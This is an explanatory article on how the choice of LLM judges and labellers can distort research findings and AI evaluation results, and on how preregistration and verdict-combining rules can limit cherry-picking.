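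Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the judge the correct answer, which few evaluations can do, so its task was unusually easy. Their accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated. For 553 of the 600 items, they took the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge designs as the truth, and they resolved only the remaining 47 by hand. On those 47, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% across all 600.

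Who picks the judge may matter, because a model may favour answers from its own family. When Gemini 3.7 Flash judged answers from another Google model, at least 96.6% of its errors in every design were false positives. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest such favouritism as a possible explanation, but they had only one answering model, so they couldn't tell it apart from general leniency.

### Models that label research data

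Many researchers now use models to measure things other than AI. A political scientist might have a model label thousands of news reports and then test whether one kind of report is more common under certain conditions. Researchers usually justify their choice of model by showing that it scores well on benchmarks or agrees with human labels on a sample. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, argue that neither is enough.

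They first compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. For comparison, two models with 70% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on about half of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while one is wrong mostly about law and the other mostly about chemistry.

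Whether this matters to a researcher depends on which cases the errors affect. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated study of 10,000 patients, some of whom receive a new antibiotic. A model reads the medical notes and labels whether each patient had a reaction such as a rash. The drug's true effect, measured as a logistic regression coefficient, is 1.0.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
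|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In the simulation, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have a reaction. The second labeller misses a quarter of the reactions in the treated group, so the measured rates are about 37.5% and 30%, and most of the drug's effect disappears. The third misses reactions mainly in the untreated group, which makes the drug look more harmful than it is. Both are more accurate than the labeller with random errors, but the second gives an estimate further from the truth, and the third is biased in the opposite direction. A researcher choosing between the second and third by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

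Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human coders. The first was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in American elementary schools. Human graders' scores for the pupils' social studies essays had given an effect of 0.44. All eight models' scores also gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human grades, at 0.73, gave a rather modest estimate, while the one with the highest estimate had a correlation of 0.65. Since every model's estimate was below the human one, averaging all eight would not have reproduced it either.

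The second study concerned Russian state television. The original coders found that reports mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Some of the models reproduced this result, but two of the eight, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite. A researcher could have published either conclusion using a reputable model and the same statistical code. Gemma had come closest to the human estimate in the essay study, so a model's success on one labelling task does not reliably predict its success on another.

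### How often labelling leads to a wrong conclusion

Two case studies can't show how common such reversals are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate their frequency across a whole field. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting hate speech, identifying stance and classifying the ideology of party manifestos, from 21 published social science studies. Eighteen models, each with several plausible prompts, produced 13 million labels.

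For each task, the team wrote hypotheses comparing two groups of texts, for a total of 2,361 hypotheses. One might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct. A model's labels could then produce a false positive (a significant difference where the human labels showed none), a false negative (no significant difference where the human labels showed one), or a sign error (a significant difference in the wrong direction).

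The headline risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + sign-error rate) / 2

The first rate applies to hypotheses without a real difference and the other two to hypotheses with one. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, close to the 53% that random labels produced. The risk was generally lower when labels were more accurate, but for some tasks it was above 50% even when the labels were more than 93% accurate on the study's measure.

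These numbers apply when an honest researcher picks a model and prompt without regard to the result. Baumann's team also asked what a dishonest researcher could do by trying every combination. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. When the team allowed only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

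The 94.4% partly reflects the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 combinations. Even if each had only a 5% chance of a false positive and all were independent, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. The result therefore reflects the researcher's freedom to choose among combinations more than flaws in the models. The 31% risk doesn't depend on repeated attempts, and it is the more worrying figure for someone reading a paper that used one model in good faith.

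The test behind that figure treats a result just below the 5% significance threshold and one just above it as opposite conclusions, even when the underlying estimates are nearly the same. The team found that the model-based and human-based estimates differed significantly in 58% to 66% of the cases counted as wrong. The models tested are also old by now, and today's stronger ones probably make fewer errors. However, the team had removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier than real research.

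Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, raise the same concern about business research, where models score investor pitches and business plans. They warn that labelling is now so cheap that researchers can keep testing prompts until one gives the result they want. They knew of no retraction or major correction in their field for this reason, but that may be because nobody had checked for the problem.

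### Agreement among three models

A sceptical reader might reasonably ask for the result to hold with more than one model, but this protects against selection only if the reader knows how many models the researcher tried.

Vaccaro makes the point with the earlier simulation of anchoring, the pull of an initial number (the anchor) on later estimates. Its 2,430 specifications combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On Vaccaro's anchoring index, zero means no effect, and studies of people typically find 0.3 to 0.6. The simulated results ranged from below zero to above 1.0.

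A researcher could pick three models from this collection that come from different families and all show human-like anchoring, then report "consistent evidence" across architectures. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness and presents the simulation only as an illustration. It shows that a robustness check can itself be cherry-picked, but not how much of the spread comes from the choice of model, since the questions and prompts varied too.

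To get a sense of the scale, suppose that an effect doesn't exist and that each model has a one-in-four chance of showing it anyway, which is close to the false-positive rate of the better models in Baumann's study. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent. The researcher tries k models and, if at least three show the effect, reports three of those.

| Models tried | Chance of finding three that "agree" |
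|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 9 | 40% |
| 18 | 86% |

All four researchers could publish the same sentence about three models, but it would be strong evidence from the first researcher and almost worthless from the last. Vaccaro therefore argues that a study that commits to three models and reports all three provides far stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked.

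Real models share many of their errors, which weakens the check even for an honest researcher. If the three models always made the same mistakes, the chance of a false agreement would be 25%, the same as for one model. For example, three models in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) labelled texts for their stance on abortion. With a neutral prompt, all three underestimated the share of texts opposed to abortion, by 24 to 40 percentage points.

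Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether agreement between judges from different companies makes their conclusions more reliable. They had judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine AI models again and compared the judges' conclusions with the human votes. The votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairings of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23, but both were wrong about the same one, so requiring the two to agree did not improve accuracy.

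GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, did much worse. It reached a significant conclusion on 14 of the pairings and matched the voters on only seven. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Luna shared with Haiku, seven out of eight were right, but 15 of the 23 pairings were left with no conclusion. Adding a second judge can therefore reveal a bad one, but it can't show that a judge is good, because without human votes an evaluator who sees two judges agree doesn't know which of these situations applies.

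"Right" here means that a judge agreed with Arena's voters, who may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. The two larger Claude judges agreed with voters less often than Haiku did, but that doesn't make them worse judges of quality.

### When a ranking survives a change of judge

Changing the judge often affects scores more than rankings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had five other judges score the same solutions as its main judge. The lenient judges gave model-written solutions 6 to 18 points more than the human reviewers did. Stricter judges passed fewer solutions, but the systems ranked in the same order under every judge. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models personalise their answers, found a similar pattern when it replaced its judge. Absolute scores changed more than the main ranking did, although a secondary ranking was more sensitive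 to the choice of judge.

Rankings can survive because much of the difference between judges is general strictness. A judge's score for a system can be written as

score = quality of the system + strictness of the judge + the judge's bias towards that system + noise

Subtracting one system's score from another's removes the judge's strictness, since it affects both equally. Averaging over many items reduces the noise. Bias towards a particular system remains, and it reverses the order of two systems when it favours the worse one by more than the difference in quality. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the systems differ greatly in quality and the judge isn't biased towards any of them.

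Han and Kim found judges for which this condition failed. They had preregistered the hypothesis that rankings would remain stable, with a median correlation above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters'. They measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs. The two best judges had a tau of 0.89, so each reversed two pairs. The median judge, at 0.67, reversed six, and Luna, at 0.17, reversed 15. The hypothesis failed, and it would have failed even without Luna, because the median would have been 0.78.

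The preferences behind these reversals were systematic. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while two newer Claude judges ranked it fourth. More data did not help much, because a larger sample reduces noise but not a judge's bias. For the two best judges, 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the voters' preference in 22 of the 23 pairings with a sizeable gap, but the other three judges failed to reproduce it in 26% to 70% of the pairings at any sample size Han and Kim tested.

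Ayyagari's results fall between these positions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ten models in ten separate runs, the same models always took the top places, and only adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs, though answers cut off by a length limit may explain some of this. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one would expect in advance, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them.

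Rankings are least stable among models with similar scores. When Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini against the published results of 27 other models, three identical runs of the default judge placed it 11th, 7th and 11th. A developer could gain four places without changing the judge, by repeating the run and reporting only the best result. Stable rankings don't help with many safety results, because these are absolute numbers, such as an attack success rate or the share of outputs that pass a threshold, and depend directly on how strict the judge is.

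Evaluators could choose the judge that performs best in validation tests, but which judge that is depends on the test. Norman and colleagues ranked judges on three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed in the top three on all of them. An evaluator who prefers another judge because of its verdicts may well find a benchmark that appears to justify the choice.

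## Fixing the models and rules before the results

A preregistration lets readers check that the evaluator did not choose the models and judges because of the results. The plan for a study that uses several models needs more detail than most plans in psychology, because each model has its own version, prompt and settings. It also needs a rule for items on which the models disagree.

### What the plan has to settle

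Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents covers most of these decisions. A plan that follows it gives the exact identifier of every model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access for any model that runs on a company's servers. For a downloadable model, the plan identifies the exact file and any quantization, a form of compression that can change the model's answers. The plan must also include the prompts word for word, because even small changes in formatting can alter the results.

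| Decision | What the plan states | What the evaluator could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Exact versions, with a promise to report all of them | Leave out the models with unwelcome results |
| Prompts and settings | Full text, temperature, limits on length and time | Reword the prompt until the result appears |
| Retries | What triggers a retry, and how many the evaluator allows | Repeat only the disappointing runs |
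| Refusals and unreadable outputs | Whether to retry them, exclude them or count them as a category | Choose the treatment that improves the score |
| Judges | Versions, prompts and settings | Switch judges after seeing the verdicts |
| Disagreement between judges | The rule for combining verdicts, and who decides the remaining items | Follow whichever judge is convenient |
| Exclusions | The conditions for dropping an item | Drop awkward items |
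| Primary result | One number, its formula and the threshold for success | Put the most flattering number in the headline |

The evaluator can still report other numbers, but has to label them as exploratory. For a robustness check, the plan lists every model and prompt in advance, and the evaluator reports all the results.

Writing a good prompt requires trying a few, so Vaccaro allows pilot runs before registration and asks the evaluator to disclose them. In the plan, the evaluator reports how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether the early results influenced the hypothesis. If fourteen prompts fail and the fifteenth produces the expected pattern, that prompt is subject to the winner's curse, like the best of fifteen model variants, so the final run should use items that weren't in the pilot runs.

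The template also allows the design to depend on pilot results, as long as the evaluator writes the rule in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the evaluator adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) places registration within a complete evaluation project. The protocol has six phases:

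1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it.
4. Set up the experiment, run any pilots and collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions and register a final report, which lists and explains every deviation from the plan.

Unlike Vaccaro's template, PREP-Eval puts pilots after registration. The team can therefore change a registered plan after a pilot, but must record what it learned and what it changed. The order matters less than whether readers can see the changes. Vaccaro's approach produces a cleaner plan, while PREP-Eval's keeps a record of what the team intended before it first looked at the data.

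PREP-Eval permits deviations at any stage if the team explains them. To assess a deviation, readers also need to know whether the team had seen results before making it. Replacing a judge model because its provider withdrew it the day before the run is harmless. If the team makes the same replacement the day after the verdicts came in, it could be a legitimate fix or a way to get a better score, and readers can't tell which from the stated reason alone.

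Carro and colleagues apply their protocol retrospectively to a red-teaming project that trained a model to write prompts causing GPT-3 to produce false statements. They express the project's goal as a false-statement rate above 70%. When human labels guided the training, 74% of GPT-3's completions were false. With ChatGPT's labels, the reported figure was 76%, but these completions were not particularly likely to be false and were often toxic or nonsensical. A plan with only the 70% threshold would have counted both results as successes, so the plan also has to specify whose labels determine the false-statement rate.

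### A clause for the 100 transcripts

For the earlier example of 100 red-teaming transcripts and three judges, the central clause of a plan might read:

> Judges A, B and C each classify every transcript once as harmful or not harmful, and the final verdict is the one that at least two of them give. The primary result is the percentage of all 100 transcripts with the final verdict "harmful". The attached file gives each judge's exact version, prompt and settings. If a judge refuses or returns an unreadable verdict, the team will rerun it once with the same settings. If it fails again, its verdict counts as missing. If verdicts are missing and no two judges agree, a named human adjudicator will decide without seeing the judges' verdicts. The team will exclude no transcripts. It will publish each judge's rate of "harmful" verdicts and list every departure from this plan with its date, the reason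 and whether anyone had seen verdicts by then.

With the verdicts from the example, this clause gives 17%. The sentences about missing verdicts can matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose judge C refuses to rule on the eight transcripts that only B and C would have flagged, which is realistic because judges tend to refuse harmful material. A and B now disagree on all eight. A team without a rule could count C's refusals as "not harmful" and report 9%, drop the eight transcripts and report 10%, or treat a refusal as a sign of harm and report 17%. Under the clause, the adjudicator decides, so the team can't choose which figure to report.

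### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. A released language model is different, since a researcher can run the whole study in an afternoon, keep the version that works and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close this gap. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Their protocol has four steps:

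1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers the full procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on the first such model and reports the result. If the model fails a registered check, such as a limit on unreadable outputs, the next eligible model takes its place.

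The eligibility rule has to be precise enough that a stranger could apply it to any new release. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so the researcher does not have to accept an unsuitable model.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to show something false. In one task, models labelled each of 100 peer reviews as written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and estimated which day had fewer calories. The researcher wants the second day to come out lower, as if a diet had worked, but nobody had been put on a diet, and the second day was actually lower in about 50% of pairs.

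The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations used leading prompts, such as one that described the diet as promising. Others changed the temperature or gave the model ten items at once. Whenever a configuration produced a false result on one model, the team checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

| Task | Counted as a false result | False results | Did not carry over | 95% interval |
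|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | At least 3% labelled AI | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | Second day lower in at least 53% | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58% to 84% |

The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on GPT 5.4, the model released just before registration, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. The paper discloses that this comparison deviates slightly from the plan, because GPT 5.4 was too new to be on the registered list of pilot models. The deviation did not make the protocol look better, since none of the five false results on GPT 5.3, the latest model on the list, carried over to Grok 4.20.

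Grok 4.20 was no harder to manipulate than GPT 5.4. It gave five false results, four of them under configurations that had not produced one on GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then tried all 11 configurations could have found one that gave a false result. The protection therefore came from committing to a single configuration.

### Why some manipulations carry over

Thomas and colleagues did not test why about a quarter of the false results persisted when the model was changed, but their published figures suggest different explanations for the two tasks.

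With the food diaries, much of it is probably chance. A model guessing at random on all 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. Across all models and configurations, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) crossed the 53% line. Among configurations that had crossed it on the previous model, 12 of 44 (27%) crossed it again, so a false result on one model did almost nothing to predict one on the next.

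This weakens the 72.7% as evidence for the protocol. Many of the 44 "manipulations" were probably chance results, and a repeat on the same model with fresh diaries might have revealed that just as well. The team set the threshold low to detect small shifts. An ordinary significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached.

The peer reviews give better evidence that models share weaknesses. Of the 197 usable results, 23 (12%) were false, but a configuration that had failed on one model failed on the next in 6 of 23 cases (26%). Four of those six came from giving the model ten reviews at once, which led to false results on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in turn. Another came from a leading prompt that worked on both GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, which are from the same maker. Models trained on similar data and with similar methods are likely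 to respond to some prompts in the same way, though six cases are too few to establish this.

A researcher could try to exploit such similarities by registering the configuration with the most extreme result or the longest record of success. With either strategy, at least 60% of the false results still failed to carry over. Among models from a single company, the figure was at least 50%, but some of these groups were very small.

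The protocol's other drawbacks are small. When the team resampled the diaries to create real differences, measurements with the next model confirmed those differences about as often as second measurements with the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day of the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for an eligible release.

The protocol's main limit for AI evaluation is that it only works when the model is a replaceable instrument. The red-teaming team could register "the next eligible release" as its judge, but not as the chatbot, because the study is about that particular chatbot. The protocol also assumes that researchers can't access the next model early. Employees of AI companies and outside testers often can, so their plans should exclude any model they could have tried before its release.

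### Registries, version histories and hashes

A plan is only useful as evidence if readers can trust its date. The simplest way to ensure this is to file the plan with an outside registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which stores a dated copy that the evaluator can't alter.

A registry can also make it harder to register several plans and mention only the one that succeeded. The blog Data Colada describes safeguards against this. Co-authors have to approve a registration, software flags plans that are too similar, and similar plans registered within days of each other link to one another. OSF makes private plans public after a set period, as Thomas and colleagues point out, so an abandoned plan eventually becomes visible.

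Evaluators can also keep the plan in their own version-control system, usually Git, which saves every version of a file. PREP-Eval allows this, and *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* offers forms that researchers can copy into their project's repository. A version history shows well how a plan developed, but it is weak proof of dates on its own, because Git takes its dates from the user's computer and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. It becomes convincing when someone outside the team holds a copy from before the run, or when the hosting service has an independent record of the upload.

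If the plan has to stay secret, for example because it contains dangerous prompts, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of it before the run and the plan itself afterwards. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone can recompute the hash from the published plan and check that it matches the earlier one. If the earlier hash appeared somewhere with a reliable date, a match proves that the exact file existed by then.

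The hash hides the file's contents until the evaluator releases the file, so an evaluator could publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that worked. The file should include some random text, because otherwise someone could guess a very short plan, such as "majority of A, B and C", and check the guess against the hash.

A registry is the best choice for most evaluations. The evaluator can add the hash of a file with the full prompts and settings, which keeps the public plan short and still fixes every detail. None of these methods proves that the evaluator hadn't run the study before registering it.

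### A second judge in practice

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a plan for a second judge needs to contain. The study trained models to play the user in test conversations with companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, and to reveal personal matters only when the chatbot had earned their trust. DeepSeek-v4-pro was the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 then rejudged three versions of the simulated user on the same items to check whether the direction or order of the results depended on the judge. Neither judge found a clear difference in any of the three comparisons between versions.

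A check like this can itself lead to selective reporting if the team decides afterwards what the second judge's results mean. The plan should include a verdict rule, which defines a contradiction between the judges, and an escalation trigger, which sets out when someone else has to decide. For these comparisons, the verdict rule could count a contradiction if only one judge finds a clear difference, or if both do but in opposite directions. The trigger could send any such comparison to human raters. Liu and colleagues used human raters for a different question, when two model judges disagreed about how lifelike a simulated user was. The raters, who were members of the project team, chose the simulated user as more like a real person in 68.3% of 300 blind judgements.

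In the same study, the team released the only simulated user that met two conditions. Its ranking of 12 chatbots had to correlate at 0.95 or higher with an existing ranking, and no chatbot's score could change detectably. The team acknowledges that it did not preregister these conditions and arrived at them after withdrawing a different conclusion. The released simulated user reached 0.993, so a somewhat stricter threshold would not have changed which one was released. A threshold of 0.85 would also have admitted a smaller version, which reached 0.853 with no detectable change in scores. The 0.95 threshold may well be sensible, but without a dated plan readers can't tell whether the team would have chosen it in advance.

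### Where plans fail

A registered plan can be too vague to constrain the analysis, or can describe a different analysis from the published one. A blog post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), examined a paper on replication that was presented as preregistered. The project's OSF page had two dated plans, but neither seemed to describe the paper's main analysis. One covered an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the other covered exploratory work that did not appear in the paper. A dated plan is therefore useful only once someone has compared it with the results.

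Data Colada argues that a preregistration should contain only what helps readers separate planned analyses from exploratory ones, since other information gets in the way. Vaccaro's long template seems to conflict with this, but in a study with several models, details such as a retry limit or a judge's prompt can reveal a change from the plan. A practical test is whether a stranger with the plan and the raw outputs would calculate the same primary result. A plan of any length is too vague if two careful people could follow it and get 9% and 17%.

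Evaluators who run the study first and register it afterwards are harder to deal with. Vaccaro's template makes them attest that data collection has not begun, so they can still register late, but only by lying explicitly instead of leaving something out. Carro and colleagues rely on outside feedback, because a team that has already finished its runs may have to repeat them if a reviewer or regulator can demand even small changes to the plan. Some journals go further with registered reports. Maziarz explains in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that authors submit their plan first and conduct the experiment only after the journal has provisionally accepted it. The journal's decision no longer depends on the result, so the authors have less reason to search for a good one. Only the protocol of Thomas and colleagues makes an early run impossible, at least for researchers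 without early access.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration should be required for AI experiments because they are so cheap to repeat, though some researchers doubt that it is worth the trouble for the same reason. Vaccaro adds that meta-analysts, who can reanalyse published studies almost for free, already register their plans. Publishing the code isn't a full substitute for preregistration, because it lets others reproduce the reported run but doesn't show which prompts and models the evaluator tried and dropped. Others could discover that a result is fragile by testing alternatives themselves, but reviewers rarely have the time.

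A company can change a model on its servers after registration without changing the model's name. Camuffo and colleagues recommend fixing the version and date and keeping a fixed set of items for audits. The red-teaming team could have each judge rule on the same 50 old transcripts at the start and end of the run. If clearly more verdicts change than the judge's usual test–retest disagreement would explain, the model has probably changed. The team should specify in its plan whether it would then repeat the run or report the two periods separately. Downloadable models avoid most of this problem, although different hardware or numerical precision can still alter their outputs. Vaccaro also suggests archiving all inputs and outputs. Others can then check the analysis even if the provider withdraws the model and they can't repeat the run.

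Preregistration allows exploration, but it can be awkward for people who normally work out their methods as they go. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* reports that six doctoral students struggled to specify some decisions before they had trained a model. Researchers therefore complete its forms in two phases, the first before they begin and the second after training and validation but before they open the test data. They can experiment freely in between without learning which choices would improve the final score.

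A plan can also define a large search in advance. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested whether a model can safely stop reasoning once it has given the same answer several times in a row. The team preregistered a test of 3,520 versions of this stopping rule against three sets of requirements for accuracy and savings. On the training problems, 478 versions met at least one set, which would have been enough for a paper reporting a positive result. On the separate selection problems, none did. A different method, based on the model's confidence in its answer, met all three sets, so the requirements could be met.

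## Rules that turn several verdicts into one

The plan for the 100 transcripts used a majority vote, but evaluators use several other rules. These differ in how much judging they require, the errors they tend to make and the number they produce. Some don't require every judge to read every transcript. For instance, if a transcript counts only when all three judges flag it, B only has to read the 12 that A flagged, and C only the 8 that both A and B flagged.

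| Rule | Who reads what | Judge calls | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A alone | A reads all 100 | 100 | 12% |
| All three must flag | A reads 100, B reads 12, C reads 8 | 120 | 6% |
| A and B, with C as tie-breaker | A and B read 100, C reads 16 | 216 | 17% |
| One flag is enough | A reads 100, B reads 88, C reads 76 | 264 | 40% |
| Majority of three | All three read 100 | 300 | 17% |

Only the full majority vote lets the team publish every judge's overall flag rate, because under the other rules at least one judge reads only some of the transcripts or none.

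### Votes and thresholds

A single primary judge costs the least to run and is the easiest to explain, but any leniency or strictness in that judge directly affects the result. Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 20% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, their errors are independent, and 15 of the 100 transcripts are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful transcripts missed | Harmless transcripts flagged | Expected flags (15 are correct) |
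|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 20.5 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.8 |
| All three must flag | 48.8% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| One flag is enough | 0.8% | 27.1% | 37.9 |

The same 15 harmful transcripts and three reasonably good judges can therefore produce a rate of 6%, 17% or 40%, depending on the rule. Requiring unanimity misses about half of the harmful transcripts, while counting any single flag catches nearly all of them but also flags 23 harmless ones. Both rules estimate the overall rate poorly. The majority rule does well here partly because harm is fairly common. If only one transcript in 100 were harmful, it would still flag between three and four, most of them wrongly.

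The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* uses a majority vote of three judges to decide whether a chatbot's answer contains each fact that experts expected. When the same panel regraded the same answers, the chatbots' scores barely changed, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. But most of the panel's disagreements involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seems to apply stricter criteria than the other two judges, so a different panel could have given different scores that were just as repeatable.

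Some judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and evaluators often take the median. The median of three scores reaches a threshold exactly when at least two of the scores do, so using it is equivalent to a majority vote. If A, B and C had scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 and flagged those they scored 6 or higher, the median would flag the same 17. An average can give a different result because one extreme score can pull it across the threshold. Scores of 4, 5 and 10 have a median of 5 but an average of 6.3, so only the average would reach the threshold of 6.

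When judges choose among more than two verdicts, the result can also depend on whether the verdicts are grouped before or after the vote. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models about social stereotypes and collected 8,000 explanations of their answers. Three judges sorted each explanation into one of five classes: endorsing the stereotype, endorsing it with qualifications, analysing it neutrally, denying it, or refusing to answer. The first two classes counted as bias. In 672 cases, each judge chose a different class. An earlier procedure had let one judge settle these ties. The final procedure first reduced each judge's class to "bias" or "no bias" and then took the majority, which changed 171 conclusions.

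Suppose one judge chooses endorsement, another chooses qualified endorsement, and the judge that settles ties chooses neutral analysis. The earlier procedure gives "no bias", although two of the three judges chose classes that count as bias. When two judges choose the same class, both procedures give the same answer, so all 171 changes must come from the 672 three-way splits. The changes affect only 2% of all explanations but a quarter of the splits. If a plan specifies only a "majority of three judges", the team could choose between the procedures after seeing the results.

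### Two judges and a tie-breaker

With yes-or-no verdicts, two judges and a tie-breaker always give the same result as a three-way majority. If A and B agree, they form a majority, so C can't change the outcome. If they disagree, C's verdict decides under both rules. In the example, A and B both flag 8 transcripts and disagree on 16. C flags 9 of those 16, so both rules flag 17 in total. As a tie-breaker, C reads only 16 transcripts instead of 100.

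How often the third judge is needed depends on which two go first. A and C disagree on 29 transcripts and B and C on 23, both more than A and B, so starting with A and B requires the third judge least often. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, two of the three judges would have been enough to reach the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the facts checked, depending on the pair.

The two rules can give different results if C sees A's and B's verdicts, because it may then follow one of them. They can also differ when there are more than two possible verdicts, since C may give one that neither A nor B gave. The team also has to name the tie-breaker in advance. Otherwise, it could try several third judges on the 16 disputed transcripts and choose among their results, which could fall anywhere from 8% to 24%.

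### Stronger models and people as adjudicators

An adjudicator often sees more information than a tie-breaker does, including the first judges' reasons. Each decision therefore takes more work, so most evaluators send an adjudicator only the cases on which the first judges disagree.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* used a fourth model to settle disagreements among three judges in a study of why coding agents submit faulty programs after testing them. The judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) read the records of 249 failed runs and marked which of six weaknesses the agent's own testing had, such as covering too few cases. They gave identical sets of labels for 104 runs, and the study kept those labels. The other 145 runs went to GPT-6 Astra, which saw the judges' labels and reasons but not their names. Its instructions prohibited majority voting and deference to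 any one judge, and it could add a weakness that all three had missed.

The 58% dispute rate mostly reflects a strict definition of agreement, under which a run avoided adjudication only if all three judges agreed about all six weaknesses. The judges' kappa for each weakness ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. These values and how often the judges used each label imply that all three agreed about any one weakness in roughly 75% to 98% of runs. Multiplying the six rates gives 43%, close to the 42% of runs that avoided adjudication.

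GPT-6 Astra seems to have found more faults than the first judges. All six weaknesses were more common in the final labels than in the judges' average verdict. The rate of tests that covered too few cases, for example, rose from 68.1% to 73.1%. The increases came entirely from the 145 disputed runs, because the study left the others unchanged. Astra may well have been right, but the disputed runs then faced a stricter standard than the undisputed ones.

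*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used a human annotator to settle disagreements between two models. The benchmark tests whether models can check the claims that peer reviewers make about a scientific paper. To produce the correct labels for 800 claims, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each decided whether a claim was supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. They agreed on 60.0% of the claims when using the authors' discussion with the reviewers, and on 57.4% when using the paper itself. For each disputed claim, the annotator saw both labels in random order without the models' names, so a preference for one company's model or for the first option could not systematically favour either model.

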